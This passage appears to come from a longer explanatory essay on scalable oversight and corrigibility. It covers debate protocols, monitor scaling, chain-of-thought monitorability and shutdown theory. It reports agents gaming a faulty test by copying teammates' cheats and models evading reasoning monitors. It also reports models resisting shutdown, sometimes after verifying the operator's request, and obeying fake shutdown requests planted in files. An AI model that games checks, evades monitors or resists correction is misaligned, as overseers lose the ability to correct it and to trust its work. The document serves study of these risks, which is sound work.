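Checking a plan is also hard when its effects appear only after someone carries it out. The engineer can confirm that no two crossing streets ever get a green light together, but she can't tell from the plan whether drivers will start cutting through a residential street to avoid the new red lights.

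Judges also make systematic errors, which are more harmful than random ones. If a judge's errors are random, a developer who relies on its scores still gets better answers, though not as good as a perfect judge would pick. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When it picks the best of 4,096 candidates, it gets about half the improvement that a perfect judge would. But if judges reliably overrate confident answers, adding more judges doesn't help, and an AI trained on their verdicts learns to sound confident. The same paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a fixed artificial judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the true quality peaked and then fell.

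### Debate

Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let a weaker judge evaluate a stronger AI. The method with the most developed theory is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
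3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the question, not every argument about the two places.

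The method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to settle whether this is true for any given kind of question. Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they require. They model the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI can show it a solution to check, it can answer questions in the class NP, such as the one about 8,051. If a second AI can reply to the first, the judge can answer questions one level above NP, and each further reply adds a level. When the number of replies can grow polynomially too, perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class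 of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially long.

Suppose an AI claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. It must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. If those counts add up to 169, at least one of them is wrong. The AI's opponent points to a wrong half, the AI must split that half the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that last number is prime, so she can catch the error without counting the primes herself.

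Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people aren't programs and no real AI plays perfectly. In their one experiment, a judge program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar committed to their answers and then chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the digits.

### A novice and two chess engines

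A chess novice playing White knows little more than how the pieces move. Her king stands on the back row behind three pawns that haven't moved, and a white rook in the corner guards that row. Engine A recommends using this rook to take an undefended pawn at the far end of the board. Engine B warns that Black's rook will then move to White's back row and give checkmate.

If A disagrees, it has to name an escape, such as a square for the king. The novice looks at that square and sees that the black rook attacks it or that a white pawn is standing on it. After checking each escape A proposes in this way, she knows that A's move loses, although she would not have spotted the danger herself. She has examined only one of the roughly 700 million ways the next six turns could go, assuming about 30 legal moves at each turn.

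She didn't have to predict either engine's moves, but she relied on B to find the refutation if there was one. Suppose instead that A's move is a subtle mistake that loses the game for White only against excellent play, and that the engines settle the argument by playing on. If A is rated 400 points above B, it will probably win anyway, and the novice will conclude that the move was good. Debate can work with a judge much weaker than the debaters, as long as the debaters are close to each other in ability. Irving and colleagues get equal debaters by using two copies of one model, but two copies are likely to overlook the same things.

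### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue over physics questions in front of human judges. They found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but could not stop one they call obfuscated arguments. In this trick, the dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither side knows where the error is.

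For example, suppose two debaters disagree about whether a large number is prime. A fast test can show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would have to make progress on finding the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers of the kind used in encryption.

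The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 50 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound. Correct claims can also be hard for a judge to verify. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

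The 2018 theorem doesn't address this problem because it allows the honest debater unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

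### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's job. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. An estimator gives the probability that each one is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, if the prover named the direction correctly, it earns more the further off the estimator was.

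Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The proof that an honest prover can win requires that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question it raises. It also requires stability, so that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favorable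 studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study puts at most a 20% chance of error on the conclusion. In a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could mean up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion.

If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still hold its own against a dishonest prover when stability fails. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently. Three of the researchers found the error and repaired it.)

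The limits on the safety half of the theorem matter more here. It holds on average over a given range of questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a rare question where an error would be disastrous, or on questions unlike those in training. It shows that a good estimator exists and needs not much more compute than the prover, but the proof constructs this estimator using the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. Developers have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar one. The last round also treats human judgment as the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the open problems.

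### How oversight scales with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared both with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. They expect skill at any such game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly.

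They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer:

| Game | What the overseer does | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the killer hidden among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
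| Backdoor Code | Spots a flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

These estimates already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the overseer has a 600-point advantage in some game when both sides are equally able, and the system to be overseen is 1,000 points more capable. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. In five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so all five succeed about 62%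 of the time. But if neither side has an advantage at equal ability, each of the five steps succeeds only 24% of the time, and all five succeed less than 0.1% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a single step.

Nesting therefore magnifies an advantage that the overseer already has. Engels and colleagues found that one step is best when the game favors the opponent. Their calculation assumes that each system that passes becomes a trustworthy overseer and that the steps don't affect one another, which they acknowledge may be false in practice. The opponents were models instructed to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. These percentages depend too much on the games to serve as estimates of real risk, but they do show that a developer who relies on nested oversight has to know the slopes of two lines beyond the range of models measured so far.

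### When a weak judge benefits from help

Debate experiments have had mixed results. Some of the successes came from reading tests where only the debaters could see the passage, so debate may have helped more by bringing out evidence than by improving judgment. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answer, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

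Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of merely noting that there was one. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings is a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the two in which debate failed also involved less capable models.

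The best oversight format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A developer who doesn't know how much weaker the judge is than the advisers can't be sure which format to use.

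Another approach is to give the weak judge less to do. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model only extracts simple facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a conventional program checks whether those facts amount to deception. A judge model with 7 billion parameters was quite accurate at catching deception by agents ten times its size. This method helps with the reasoning, but someone must still specify in advance which combinations of facts count as deceptive.

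### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI, a monitor that read this text would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, had it been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for such monitoring to work:

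- The model has to need written reasoning for difficult tasks.
- The text has to be in language that people can read.
- It has to reflect the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor has to notice signs of harmful behavior in it.
- Reading it has to reveal more than watching the model's actions would.

Current models already don't reliably meet some of these conditions. Levy and colleagues review experiments in which researchers planted a hint or a bias in a question that changed the model's answer but never appeared in its written reasoning. Training can make this worse when developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

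Newer models also seem harder to monitor. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when told to try, but saw no sign of reasoning hidden in code.

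If a model's design prevents it from doing long calculations internally, a developer can know before training that it will have to do them in text. Davies and Bearman want independent experts to see design details for this reason. But so far, developers have tested the finished model to find out whether that text is honest.

### Whether AI helpers fail independently

Oversight often relies on several AIs catching one another's mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.25, about 3.3% get past both (0.1² + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9).

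That is a realistic correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured 0.25 between the errors of 15 open-weight models. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers made the checks more accurate but no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28. Choosing a different type of judge may not help much, because in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and found that mistakes are even more similar among models from the same developer. As people lose the ability to check the work themselves, they will rely on AI judges that increasingly make the same mistakes.

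These studies mostly compare models that work separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how seeing one another's work affects agents. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

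Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labeled as rejected in the record, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

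Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabeled. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The cheating also didn't always last. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the effect on a new problem nearly vanished, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The reviewer's results support oversight, since it ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected almost every cheat. The failure was that the workers didn't act independently of each other. A developer who measured the 7% in isolation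 and assumed it would hold in a team would have been wrong by a factor of 13, even though the model hadn't changed.

### What a judge has to know about the next system

With oversight, the developer has to predict how well the judge will perform instead of what the system will do. They have to know that the capability gap between the two will stay within the range in which the judge is accurate. They can measure this on problems whose answers they know, but hard problems of this kind get scarcer as systems improve. For a system they haven't trained yet, they have to extrapolate from trend lines such as those of Engels and colleagues.

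They also have to know that the helpers won't fail together. Testing each helper separately can't establish this, so they have to test the whole group with the same shared records it will have when deployed. The evidence must also stay readable, whether it is a chain of thought, a finished program or the last step of a debate. A developer can partly protect its readability by choosing a suitable design and not training on the reasoning text.

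If one of these assumptions fails, the judge may not notice, because she can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one. Later events may still expose the mistake in finished work whose harm people can undo, but they will expose it too late if she has approved a plan that can't be reversed.

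## Corrigibility and the ability to correct mistakes later

When a judge approves bad work, the mistake may come to light only after the AI has acted. Corrigibility is meant to ensure that people can still stop or change the AI at that point. Developers could then put an AI to work without foreseeing what it will do or judging all its work correctly, as long as they watched for trouble and intervened when something went wrong. This is appealing when they can't predict how their next system will behave, but they still have to predict that it will let them intervene.

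### Why an AI might resist

An AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed. One that wants to make paperclips expects fewer paperclips if its programmers give it a different goal, even if it knows that they never meant it to want paperclips.

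Threatening the AI doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to defect would just have to deal with the detonator or the person first.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four things that a corrigible AI must do:

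1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It may create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

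Without the fourth condition, an AI could start an uncorrectable copy of itself and then shut down when told to. Soares and colleagues think that failing to make an agent corrigible is reason enough to abandon a project.

Programmers could penalize an AI for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button, but if it still gains from misleading them, it will look for ways to do so that the written definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The programmers would have to think of those gaps first, and they can't count on that with an agent smarter than they are. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and they want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction.

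### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues look for such an agent in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, for shutting down properly.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 8 from its normal work. If shutting down is worth 2, it will try to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value at 8 removes both incentives, but only until the utility the agent expects from its normal work changes.

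Utility indifference, which Armstrong devised, keeps the two values equal by adjusting the second one automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does, where

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses).

In the example, f is 8 − 2 = 6, so the agent expects 8 either way. It will shut down when told to, and it won't accept even a slightly worse result in its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

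This solution has two serious defects. The first is that the agent has no incentive to make sure the systems it builds can be shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control cranes and diggers on a building site. Adding a stop function would take time and reduce the expected utility of its normal work from 8 to 7.9. Without the function, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which U_S rates at −1,000. But f then rises to 8 + 1,000 = 1,008, so the agent's expected utility is still 8 if somebody presses the button. It therefore leaves out the stop function, and would do so however low U_S rated the outcome.

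The agent also has a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N if the button is not pressed is 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In a more complicated world, it might threaten to do something destructive after any disappointing outcome, so that people would shut it down.

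Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open." Holtman (2019) was more optimistic in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, where he designed a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents of any capability and proved that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes." In his model, the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. However, a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it. The proof also concerns agents with a utility function that somebody wrote down, which modern AI models don't have.

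### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the agent an incentive to seek correction. Their robot tries to do what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep her off switch working, because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good.

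Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

This is better than acting only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot will tolerate a very unreliable human, but its tolerance shrinks as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate below which it defers |
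|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

Growing capability can undermine deference in two ways. A more capable robot needs less evidence to become confident, and its proposals are harder to judge, so the human makes more errors. A robot that is 70% confident will defer to people who are wrong a tenth of the time, but a successor that is 99% confident will override them. A developer who saw the first robot defer might wrongly expect its successor to do the same.

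A robot should sometimes disregard a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. The danger is that a robot that is 99% sure but wrong will disregard people who could have corrected it. Developers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

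These numbers are for a human who is equally likely to err in either direction, whereas the human in the original model errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out what the robot does for any belief about the action and any pattern of human error. This analysis extends the result to more realistic people, but the robot still defers only if its beliefs about itself and about them favor deferring.

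### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then choose for itself.

Suppose the robot could learn for certain whether the action is good by reading old emails, which would lower its payoff by c. Disabling the switch, reading the emails and then choosing is worth 7 − c, while deferring is worth 7 − 13e, where e is the human's error rate. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the robot prefers to disable the switch whenever c is less than 1.3. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on an agent's other sources of information, as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

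The problem of fully updated deference is that an AI that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned everything it expects to learn. It may stop deferring even sooner, because if it can foresee that it will eventually know better than its programmers, it already has a reason to prevent them from shutting it down.

A fully updated AI would be harmless if it had learned what people really want, but it can learn only what its design lets it consider. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It will ask people about the color because it is uncertain about that, but no answer will make it give up paperclips. Soares and colleagues describe a similar AI whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It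 would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

A developer might try to make the AI believe that it can never finish learning. But if the AI thinks it can learn nothing more about what is good from human behavior, it has no reason to treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is wrong. The AI would need to believe that its whole way of learning might be mistaken and that people could tell when it was. Nobody has a satisfactory way to build in that belief. Uncertainty can still make a system easier to correct while it is learning, but to rely on it indefinitely, a developer has to know that the AI will eventually reach the right conclusions about what is good. Ensuring that it does is the problem of value learning, which corrigibility was supposed to make less urgent.

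### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories," or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down, so a POST agent would have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. The proposal doesn't depend on uncertainty.

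Having no preference is different from being exactly indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical jobs will take whichever pays $100 more, but someone who can't decide between becoming a surgeon and a cellist will probably still be undecided if one pays $100 more. Similarly, Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer run just because it offers slightly more of what the agent wants.

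Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose a parcel-sorting agent has a 50% chance of running for one hour and a 50% chance of running for five. It sorts 100 parcels an hour, so it expects to sort 300. If it spends six minutes disabling the shutdown button, it will certainly run for five hours and sort 490, so an ordinary agent would disable it. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately for each length. Disabling the button would leave it with 90 parcels instead of 100 in a one-hour run, and 490 instead of 500 in a five-hour run. Because disabling the button is worse for both lengths, the neutral agent leaves it alone.

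Thornley argues, but does not prove, that an agent like this would both allow shutdown and be useful. Critics have raised several different objections to the idea.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the concern that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, because the gaps sometimes leave an agent with an option worse than another it could have had. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that such agents need not play these dominated strategies. But an agent could also avoid them by choosing a plan when it starts and sticking to it. If that plan happens to include blocking the shutdown button, the agent will resist shutdown even though it never preferred a longer run.

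Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. If the quickest way to sort the parcels also cuts the button's power supply, a neutral agent will take it. Something besides neutrality has to make the agent avoid or repair such damage.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality leads agents to pass up rewards. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where the agents could press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. Agents with ordinary training often pressed it and collected more coins. The neutral agents chose at random between the short and long games, and would do so however many coins the longer game offered. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes.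 This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

A developer might accept that loss if the alternative is an AI that resists shutdown so it can run longer. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would resist without this training, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established that.

### Five goals in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Each goal has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for violating any of the other goals.

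For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is always to ask before it acts, leave the off switch alone and send only true messages. This holds even if the human is irrational, an advantage over the off-switch game. However, an agent that asks permission for everything is only as safe as the people who answer, and Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. To prove that people benefit, he assumes that they are vigilant and turn the agent off whenever, given what they know, its action would on average be worse than shutdown. This assumption brings back all the difficulties of relying on judges who are weaker than the agent.

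Nayebi extends the proof to agents that take many steps, learn their goals imperfectly and create other agents. The proof sets an upper limit on the chance that such an agent will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But it holds only under very demanding conditions.

One of the theorem's conditions restricts the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Let M be the sum of the weights on the four safety goals plus the most that the task can add. Each safety weight must be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Since the four weights together can't exceed M, 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Agents that plan ahead need a γ close to 1. Larger weights don't help, because M grows with them. With γ below 1/9, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold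 with every extra step, so it soon becomes too large to be informative.

The proof also requires the learned goals to be close to the intended ones in every situation the agent might reach, including situations unlike its training. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization. That description is fair, but developers can't predict how a successor will generalize.

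Finally, any agents that the original agent creates are corrigible because Nayebi defines creation so that they inherit the same five goals. He also uses the halting problem to show that no general method can decide whether an agent that somebody has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility.

### Whether current models resist shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether current AI models resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

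Nobody had told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that this instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes shutdown resistance to unclear instructions. The team built a similar test and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time at first and 84% after a warning that it might be shut down. When the instructions stated that shutdown had priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

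The team concluded that the original test is weak evidence of a survival drive and better evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents. A commenter on the post replied that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but prioritized explicit instructions. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find. One of the researchers answered that the results showed only that models would stop a particular shutdown to finish a particular task, not that they had a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both accounts fit the data, but they predict different behavior in a model that can find many more shortcuts, and none of these experiments tested such a model.

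Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the thirteen models behaved well. He also thinks a request to stop should change what an agent does. If people urgently tell an AI to shut down because it is about to cause a catastrophe, their request is evidence that continuing is probably a bad idea. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only for an AI that cares about avoiding the catastrophe.

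*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. It inserted a request to stop into records of agents partway through programming work and observed what the models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%, while the highest rate was 11.7%, for the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B.

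Some of the failures look like misunderstanding. After receiving a message that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Failures are harder to excuse when the model had already verified the signature, as it had in 61% of the failures in the sessions with real developers.

Removing the signature from the test raised Fable 5's failure rate on one benchmark from 0% to 23%. Ignoring an unverified message is sometimes right, since anyone might have written it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. A corrigible AI has to identify whose corrections to accept, and part of that is ordinary security engineering that doesn't require predicting the AI's behavior.

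Capability doesn't have a consistent effect on resistance across these experiments. The most capable models resisted most in Schlatter and colleagues' test, but two of the most capable were among the most compliant in *ShutdownMod*. The tests differ too much to show whether resistance is falling, so developers can't extrapolate a trend from them to the next system.

### What developers still have to foresee

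Corrigibility doesn't require developers to know what an AI will do, but it does require them to know beforehand that they will notice serious errors in time. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) warns that a plan to shut an AI down once it becomes dangerously capable may fail, because by then the AI may be able to prevent it. He considers making shutdown the AI's main goal, so that an AI able to get past its safeguards would use that ability to turn itself off. But as Soares and colleagues pointed out, an AI that wants people to shut it down may do harm to make them do it.

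How quickly people must notice a problem depends on what the AI can do. OpenAI's new monitoring allows about an hour before a pause, which may be short enough for an agent slowly corrupting a database but not for one copying itself to outside computers.

Developers also have to know that they can repair whatever the AI has done by the time they stop it. Shutting it down doesn't make a leaked password secret again, and the shutdown itself can cause damage. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI running heavy machinery on a building site should give up control the moment someone presses the shutdown button, since doing so could endanger people nearby. The more people depend on an AI, the more they need to prepare to manage without it. They can do much of this preparation without predicting the AI's behavior, by keeping backups, limiting its access and practicing shutdowns.

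The hardest thing to know is whether an AI will remain disposed to accept correction as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. This is a property prediction, because a single refusal at the wrong moment could end the chance to correct the system. A theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a reason for pessimism. Suppose a patient agent meets a situation that its training didn't cover. It can either shut down or move to one of 99 other states that it can keep returning to. For every goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states produces a goal that makes shutdown no longer the best choice. If training leaves all these goals equally likely, the agent has at most a 1% chance of choosing shutdown.

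Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Modern models learn general concepts, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. He is right that training affects behavior in new situations, but the Hugging Face incident showed that it doesn't do so reliably.

*The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's idea that rewarding deference in training could produce an AI that tends to stay corrigible and perhaps builds corrigible successors. If so, developers would only need to get close enough to corrigibility at the start, which would be a much smaller task than specifying everything people value. They would still have to know that they were close enough before depending on the AI to stay corrigible.

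As long as an AI accepts correction, developers can find and fix most of its other flaws by trial and error. They can't count on fixing a flaw in its willingness to accept correction the same way, and their tests may not reveal such a flaw. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score on their test if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down.

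## Verification and guarantees that cover every action

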